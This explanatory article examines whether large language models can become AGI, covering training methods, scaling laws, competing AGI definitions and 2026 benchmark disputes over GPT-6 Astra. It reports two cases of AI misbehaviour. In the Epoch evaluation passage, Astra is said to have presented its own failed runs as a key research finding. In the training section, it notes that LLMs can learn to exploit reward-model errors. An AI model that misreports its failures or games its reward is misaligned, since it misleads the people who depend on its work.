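# Can large language models become AGI? What experts say, why they hedge, and why surveys of their views are hard to read

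## The question and where it came from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with human breadth of ability, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. A few credible researchers say LLMs can't become AGI, and a few say they can or already have, but many more say some version of "it depends". Understanding what it depends on requires knowing a little about how LLMs are made.

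### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion of them. Training starts with an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats billions of times.

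The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A model that gave every true token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave every true token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. The network picks up some grammar, geography and arithmetic at this stage because they help with prediction, although nobody teaches it these subjects.

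The result, a base model, continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since web pages often do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is different from doing what a user asks. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the LLM produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times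 larger.

A reward model is only an estimate of human taste, and an LLM can learn to exploit its mistakes. Mathematics and programming allow something sturdier, because a simple program can check whether an answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such tasks. The barest version of it is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. Each answer received a reward r, mainly for being correct, and the training program converted the rewards into relative scores:

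A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, devotes a chapter to this "cold-start problem".

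Models learned to reason at length through the same procedure. Early LLMs did badly on problems with several steps. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) recounts that users got better results when they put worked reasoning in the prompt. Simply asking the model to think step by step also helped. DeepSeek went further and let its model R1-Zero find its own way of reasoning. In this phase, R1-Zero saw no human examples of reasoning and was rewarded for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. During training, its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, it began to check its work and try alternatives, and its accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, so DeepSeek added human-style examples and preference training to make the released model, R1, readable. OpenAI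 had already seen a similar pattern with its model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1's results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering.

Experts disagree about what this training adds, which matters for AGI. DeepSeek's researchers avoided human demonstrations because they thought a model that imitates people can't surpass them, while one trained with rewards might. Verma takes the opposite view in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", arguing that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model has already learned through prediction. Verma's experiments used only one or a few graphics processors, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

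The last step is to put the model in a loop with tools, which makes it an agent. A surrounding program lists the tools the model may use, such as a search engine or a way to run code. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The same right-or-wrong rewards also work for training agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tries them on models with under a billion parameters that search for information before answering, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of training the dominant way to build both reasoning models and agents.

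### Scaling

Scaling means improving a model with more computing power, data or parameters while leaving the basic method alone. Developers had been doing it for years. What changed in January 2020 was that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how regular the gains were. They trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss falls along a power law. For computing power C, spent in the best way, the fit is

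L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. The exponent is tiny. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes roughly a million times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, adds a floor below which the loss cannot go, and warns that such a law is a local pattern in the data and no theorem. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that the curve must flatten somewhere before zero. But they saw no sign of it flattening yet, over more than six orders of magnitude. A laboratory could estimate, before spending the money, how well a far more expensive model would predict text.

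A model's predicted loss did not show what the model would be able to do. GPT-3 was in large part a test of how loss and ability were linked. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if loss improves smoothly with size, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt might improve too. They built a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type and tested it without changing its parameters. Across 42 benchmarks, scores rose steadily with model size, and they rose faster when the prompt included examples. Scores barely improved on some tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

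Before this, the question of whether a machine could have general intelligence was mostly one of principle, such as whether manipulating symbols could ever amount to understanding. Now there was a particular kind of machine, with a known way to improve it and a price for doing so. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a July 2020 symposium by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote, "There is a clear path to explore where ten years ago, there was not." He called the path potentially "mindless" because the training only analyses the statistics of language, but doing that really well seems to require some general intelligence.

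### From GPT-3 to "Sparks"

The essayist Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most readers were at first disappointed by the GPT-3 paper, seeing a great deal of money spent for moderate gains. Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that scale is "the secret of AGI", and that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules given enough varied experience. In Branwen's account, a small network can rely on memorised sums, but one that has to predict all the arithmetic on the internet cannot store every case, so at some point the most efficient way to predict the answers is to calculate them. If the same holds for other kinds of thinking, more scale should keep producing more of them.

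In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) asked whether GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI and answered "We doubt it." In one of their tests, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. When a longer prompt presented the problem as multiple choice, GPT-3 correctly identified the mixture as safe. This could mean that GPT-3 had the relevant knowledge and the first wording failed to elicit it. Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and that a system that learns only how words relate to each other doesn't understand the world they describe. They acknowledged that their sample was small, and it came from only one model. Their results are good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but much weaker evidence about what its successors could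 become.

Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti were blunter. In a passage that *Imitating Imitation* quotes and disputes, they called it "merely uninformed science fiction" to see the beginnings of a general intelligence in GPT-3. A third view was that language models might become part of a more capable system. Chalmers thought they probably had limits in principle, in areas such as perception and action, but that engineers might couple them to other mechanisms to get around those limits. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would be no smarter than GPT-3 in any way that matters, but said they might still end up as "sub-systems in an AGI".

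GPT-3's makers, Brown and colleagues, were closer to this third answer than to Branwen's. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. The industry later added all of these while it kept scaling, so the record since 2020 does not settle the argument. Believers in scale can point out that the predictor is still the foundation, while doubters can reply that prediction alone was not enough.

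In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. The title applied the term AGI, softened by the word "sparks", to an existing language model. From then on, people argued about whether AGI had begun to arrive as well as whether it could. Papers such as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still cite the paper.

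As of December 2026, the leading models combine every kind of training described above and work as agents on long tasks in software, mathematics and research. OpenAI said in September that AGI may have arrived or be close with its model Astra. Researchers George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagreed about whether any current system counts as AGI.

### Four things the question leaves open

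That disagreement is partly about machines and partly about the wording of the question. Imagine that a journalist asks, "Could LLMs evolve into AGI?" of Ines and Tomas, two engineers who work in the same laboratory and have the same expectations. Both think a text-predicting network will never do most office jobs by itself. Both see a one-in-four chance that, within ten years, such a network will do those jobs when combined with tools and a new kind of memory. Both are sure that even this combined system could not repair a boiler.

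Ines says yes. By AGI she means a system that can do office work, and she counts the network's tools and memory as part of the LLM. She regards the new memory as one more improvement, and she thinks a one-in-four chance is enough to justify "could". Tomas says no. His AGI would have to do physical work, such as mending a boiler. He counts only the network as the LLM and thinks a new memory makes it a different machine. To him, "could" suggests that LLMs are on course to become AGI. The journalist reports that experts are divided, even though Ines and Tomas make the same forecasts.

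They define AGI differently, and so do real researchers. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

They also differ over what counts as an LLM. The term is used for GPT-3 as it came out of training, the version that contractors taught to follow instructions, R1 with its thousands of tokens of reasoning, and an agent with a search engine. Marcus and Davis tested the first of these, so applying their verdict to a 2026 agent extends it to a kind of system they had never seen.

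A language model might "evolve into" AGI by growing larger with the same method, by being trained in a new way, or by becoming one component of a larger system. The warning from Brown and colleagues was about the first route, and their suggestions were about the other two. Quoting only the warning can make them sound sceptical of language models altogether.

The word "could" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that an outcome is not ruled out, that it has a fair chance, or that one should expect it. Chalmers wrote of a "potential" path and in the same piece put human-level AGI "probably decades away". The LessWrong post used "might" about a technology that its author expected to disappoint. Marcus and Davis doubted that GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI is unreachable. None of the three said that a language model could not become part of an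 AGI, although one sounds like an optimist and the other two like pessimists.

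## What experts mean by AGI

Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition of AGI in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Musser recounts that in the same decade, a small community used the term AGI for its goal of building thinking machines, while most of the field had turned to more modest goals. Ben Goertzel, one of the community's pioneers, remembers that people took anyone who talked about AGI for a nutcase. By "general", these researchers meant that a machine could do many tasks, unlike a chess program, which could do only one. They considered human-level intelligence an arbitrary point that machines would eventually pass.

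The term has since come to mean something more advanced. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean a superhuman intelligence, or even a conscious one. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, has superhuman skill at arithmetic but can't do anything else, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

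Definitions also differ in what they count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them by unit of achievement, such as tasks performed, jobs replaced or new skills learned. The same model can score high on one of these and low on another. Expert surveys also use other terms, such as high-level machine intelligence.

### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must work largely by itself and do better than people, not just match them, but how it thinks is irrelevant. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work such as repairing boilers counts, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given machine is AGI.

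In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked why economic value should define general intelligence at all, since that leaves out things like care and ethical judgement. Johnson also argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the bar for AGI could move even if the machine stayed the same.

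For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the meaning of AGI, because Microsoft would lose them if AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the published wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject profit as a measure in *A Definition of AGI* because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Under a profit test, a price war could also delay AGI by reducing the profits that OpenAI's systems could generate.

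In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. That arrangement lasted until April 27, 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concludes from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone.

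### Levels of performance

Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single finish line with a ladder in "Levels of AGI" (2023). They grade what a system can do and ignore how it does it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out the rungs:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
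| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Systems are also classed as narrow or general. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only Emerging. According to Aguilera Briones, the Competent level matches what most people had previously meant by AGI.

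Whether a model counts as AGI depends heavily on how many tasks must meet the required level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the requirement as performance across most tasks, while *Defining AI Agents* describes a minimum threshold across tasks. Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile on 80 tasks out of 100 and does worse than an unskilled person on the other 20. It is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" is enough, but it hasn't even reached Emerging if every task must meet the threshold. Current models are uneven in this way.

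Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property, and propose five degrees of it based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argue in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that breadth is the key property and that the language models of 2023 already had it. They compare those models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now call the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though any modern computer is far faster.

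### A profile of mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They base their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which grew out of a century of statistical work on test results and divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. They chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and made each ability worth 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

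| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
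| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the odd one out among images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The most important scores here are the zeros for long-term memory storage. Both models could use what was in the current conversation, but in these tests neither could retain anything new afterwards. Developers work around this by giving the model very large amounts of text each time or by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. This is disputable, because people also compensate for poor memory, for example by keeping a diary, and few would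 call that an illusion.

The total depends on choices that the team acknowledges, such as weighting the ten scores equally. Adding the scores can hide a crippling gap, since a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%. Multiplying them instead would give GPT-5 a zero. People grade the tests by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. The tests also leave out physical skill, and the team warns that a score does not predict how much work a system could automate.

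Even so, the 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who has doubted language models since GPT-3, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them. People with very different expectations can evidently agree on a definition. The authors also wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns tasks it has not met before. He thinks measuring performance instead is a mistake. A model may play chess better after a million practice games than a beginner does after ten, but its skill alone is little evidence of how well it learns. Chollet's doubts about language models start from this definition.

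The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, turns the idea into a standard for AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything people can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, its third test, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. About 500 members of the public took part in the human trials, and people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

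OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, played under two setups. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the adapted one, it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the system condensed long conversations. Its best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but acknowledged that Astra had passed the human level on this measure.

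Scores have since risen further. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one in ARC Prize's tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Counting moves captures only part of what Chollet meant. Astra learned each game quickly, but it had already read a large share of the internet, and the count leaves out anything learned before the game. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, made a related complaint to Musser. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Human players also start with a lifetime of experience, and it is hard to decide how much earlier experience to count for each side.

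### Doing without the term

Some researchers would rather stop using the term. In a keynote that R&D World reported, Marcus said AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now". His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, keep the "general" and drop the "intelligence". They found that models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests were a poor guide to which models people preferred, and that doing well on such tests did not carry over reliably to everyday language tasks. They would measure generality directly, as the average performance of a model M over a range of tasks:

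E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is how well the model does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how often each kind of task comes up. They add that an average is not enough, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. So they also look at how success falls as tasks get harder.

This is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but choosing Q reopens the old argument about which tasks matter and how much. Today's models look very general if Q is mostly office work, but not if half of it is plumbing.

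### One set of models, several verdicts

One test of paid work that helps apply these definitions to the best models of late 2026 is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. GPT-5 scored 57% on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, so two reasonable measures can give very different results for the same model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

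Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders marked each output against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues stress that a task with this score still counts as failed. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

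In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer and older models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six met the employee standard on any task. The sample is small, since *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the October test at 11 tasks, and all came from one research organisation.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, sets a looser standard. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is only one part. After asking Fable 5.2 to make a film in code, reprogram a small keyboard and launch a business, he called the model "almost" AGI.

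| Definition | Evidence on the models of late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index; no model met Epoch's employee standard | Not yet |
| Profit of about $100 billion, as reported for the Microsoft contract | The new agreement has no such test | Lapsed |
| Levels of AGI | Far better than unskilled adults at many tasks, but short of Epoch's staff at their own work | Emerging: yes. Competent: depends on the tasks |
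| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | The project's page gives scores only up to GPT-5, at 57% | Not shown |
| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as a human | On ARC-AGI-3, up to 100% adapted and 79% standard | No, according to ARC Prize |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | Mollick's own trials of Fable 5.2 | Almost |
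| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality, at any level of skill | Models handle an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, since 2023 |
| No definition worth having | The same results | No verdict |

The "not yet" in the first row may not last, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. However, the index is more lenient than the charter, since it covers only remote freelance projects and counts a tie with the professional as a success. Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that only a performance-based definition supported the claim that AGI had arrived. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so his ratings, like the verdicts in this table, are one person's judgement.

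### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The people arguing about AGI in September 2026 were using several of these definitions at once. At a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that it "might be about this model". He particularly emphasized how well Astra could operate a computer, filling in forms and moving through web pages faster than people do.

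Brockman's statement made headlines, but it was heavily hedged. He spoke of an era and a feeling, and left it to future observers to name the date. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral. He had also said earlier in the year that AGI was already here, but by a modest definition. R&D World reported that he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

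Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman had cited Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, but Walsh pointed out that the test covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems. He doubted that any single test for AGI could exist.

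Johnson objected instead that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against, so she did not think the public evidence showed that it was AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She argued that a high score shows strong performance on a benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence.

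ARC Prize supplied the best evidence that OpenAI's Astra was AGI, but wrote that it was not claiming this. OpenAI's launch post quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who called Astra the best model it had ever tested and "a meaningful step change". When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world doesn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The headline refers to the gap between Astra's results on two test setups. The standard setup compares models under identical conditions, and the adapted one tests a model with the memory features its maker built for it. The foundation considers both legitimate, but says that a future AGI should be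 able to pass on the standard setup.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before another leader of the company suggested that AGI was here. The remarks are compatible, since a vague term can still help sell a product, but together they make it hard to treat either as a technical finding.

### The essay in *Nature*

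Seven months before Astra, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that existing systems qualified as AGI. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), is subtitled "The evidence is clear".

They begin with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation, and argue that current AI would have satisfied him. The best systems can do many of the clever things people do, and they aren't limited to one kind of problem. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the matter is "straightforward" once one clears up some confusions, compares machines with people fairly and avoids bias in favour of humans. They also think fear of the consequences keeps some people from accepting their conclusion. In an article about the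 essay, Erika Johnson of UC San Diego connects this with Turing's description of a "heads in the sand" response.

The request for a fair comparison between AI and humans is partly justified. Walsh would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, but no individual person has all of them either. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing AI with one well-educated adult. Even by this fairer standard, GPT-5 fell well short, mainly because of memory, vision and speed.

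The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some details of the essay's argument but objects more to its question, because the essay shifts from general intelligence to AGI. The two terms now set different expectations, so a reader who accepts the essay's claim about general intelligence can come away believing a much stronger one about AGI. Someone may grant that a chatbot has a general kind of intelligence, as a ten-year-old does, without believing that it could do most of the work in an economy, which is what AGI means in OpenAI's charter.

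Other researchers reject the conclusion on different grounds. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Those who think AGI has arrived disagree about when, so they cannot all have been reporting the same event. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced it in 2023, Chen and colleagues in February 2026, and Huang celebrated its arrival again that September.

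### Banning the word

David Chalmers, the philosopher who saw a potential path to AGI in GPT-3, has a test for arguments like this. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he suggests barring the contested word and asking whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about. The disagreement they state must be part of the original dispute and must not depend on the meaning of another word. If they can state one, at least part of the dispute is about the world, and if they can't, they have probably been arguing about language. Ines and Tomas, the two engineers with identical forecasts, would have no disagreement left to state.

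Without the word AGI, Brockman and Walsh may not have much left to disagree about either. Walsh claims that Astra fails at some things an eight-year-old finds easy. Brockman had said earlier in 2026 that OpenAI's models still struggled with some very basic tasks, and he expected AGI itself to be "jagged", meaning superb at some things and poor at others. He could accept Walsh's claim without changing his mind about Astra. They disagree about whether a machine with such gaps should be called AGI.

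Brockman and Marcus have a real disagreement. Brockman predicted that within a couple of years AI would handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Marcus thinks that the gains from scaling have begun to shrink and that language models make mistakes when a task differs from what they were trained on. One can check both claims by watching what the models do, without first defining AGI.

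Agüera y Arcas also makes the factual claim that mastering language gives an LLM an open-ended range of other abilities. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, which researchers can investigate by studying the networks. No experiment will settle Bach's point about reading the whole internet, because nobody denies that LLMs read far more than people do, and the remaining question is how much that should count against them.

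Aguilera Briones expects part of the argument to survive any amount of evidence. He borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's notion of an essentially contested concept, a term such as "art" or "democracy" that both describes a thing and praises it. Calling a machine intelligent also partly ranks it, so people who value different things will apply the word differently even when they agree on every fact.

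Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter, because a great deal can depend on a word. Until April 2026, the meaning of AGI helped determine what Microsoft owned. Aguilera Briones worries about laws and contracts that might still use the term, since whoever writes the definition also decides when the condition has been met. In those cases people have good reason to argue about the word, but they would do better to write down the test they have in mind.

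### Have the goalposts moved?

Believers in AI often complain, with some justification, that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, including the victories at chess and Go and the rise of chatbots, to keep the two apart. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include prominent sceptics, call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

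The usual reply is that the early tests measured the wrong thing. People once took skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because humans who played well were usually good at other things too. Then programs learned to play superbly but could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a test. Dhar and colleagues make a similar complaint about modern puzzle tests, whose scores did not predict everyday usefulness very well.

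This reply is more convincing from people who state a test's limits before a machine passes it. ARC Prize did so with ARC-AGI-3, and it conceded the point about efficiency when Astra proved it wrong. Walsh's hat bet is a weaker commitment because he named no particular task. People can keep trying new tasks in search of one that an eight-year-old can do and an enormous program can't, so a model could improve for years without Walsh losing the bet.

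Enthusiasts have also changed the standard for AGI, usually by lowering it. Making an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars falls far short of outperforming people at most valuable work, and Mollick says his own definition excludes most jobs.

Sometimes a test gets harder for purely practical reasons. Hong and colleagues dropped one task from Epoch's test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task made sense for a test meant to find out what AI still can't do, but it means that Epoch's finding that no model met its standard on any task excludes a task that a model could usually do.

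## What counts as a language model, and what counts as becoming AGI

The meaning of "large language model" has also broadened, from a text predictor to whole products built around one. Experts who deny that LLMs can reach AGI often mean the text predictor alone, while those who believe LLMs can reach it usually mean something closer to the products.

### Five systems and one name

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives the strictest definition, under which an LLM is only the function that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. A separate program has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the function again, and an outer loop has to alternate between the user's messages and the replies. By this definition, the GPT-3 network is an LLM and ChatGPT is an application that contains one, though Shanahan notes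 that people also call ChatGPT an LLM.

Reinforcement learning doesn't change the form of this function, which still takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. At first the probabilities estimate what a human writer would put next, but after training for reasoning they favour tokens that tend to lead to right answers. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) defines LLMs by next-token prediction and counts the reasoning models o1 and R1 among them. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), which tested o1 on planning problems, instead classed it as a "large reasoning model", "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier LLMs. The paper acknowledged that o1's mechanism was a matter of speculation.

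The word "language" fits less well when a model also handles images and actions. Developers convert a picture into numbers that the network processes alongside the text, and they can write a robot's movements as tokens too. *LLMs4All* allows for training on text "and increasingly other modalities". Shanahan writes of "multi-modal LLMs", but switches to "LLM-based systems" once the model controls a robot. The label matters because Marcus and Davis objected that GPT-3 learned only how words relate to each other, and it is much less clear that this objection applies to a network trained on video and movement.

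An agent adds tools and an external memory to a language model. The memory stores a record of earlier work and puts the relevant parts into the next prompt. One of the tools might be a proof checker, an ordinary program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument but can't produce the argument itself. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as applications built around an LLM and calls it confusing to refer to them as LLMs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the term in its title and treats memory, tools and action as extensions to the LLM.

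Gary Marcus uses a much stricter definition of a language model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he insisted that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". He pointed to leaked source code containing a 3,167-line file of if-then rules with 486 branch points, which he considers classical symbolic AI. He applies the same reasoning to tools, because a model that runs code hands part of the job to a symbolic system. He therefore calls Claude Code "neurosymbolic", a mixture of neural networks and explicit rules.

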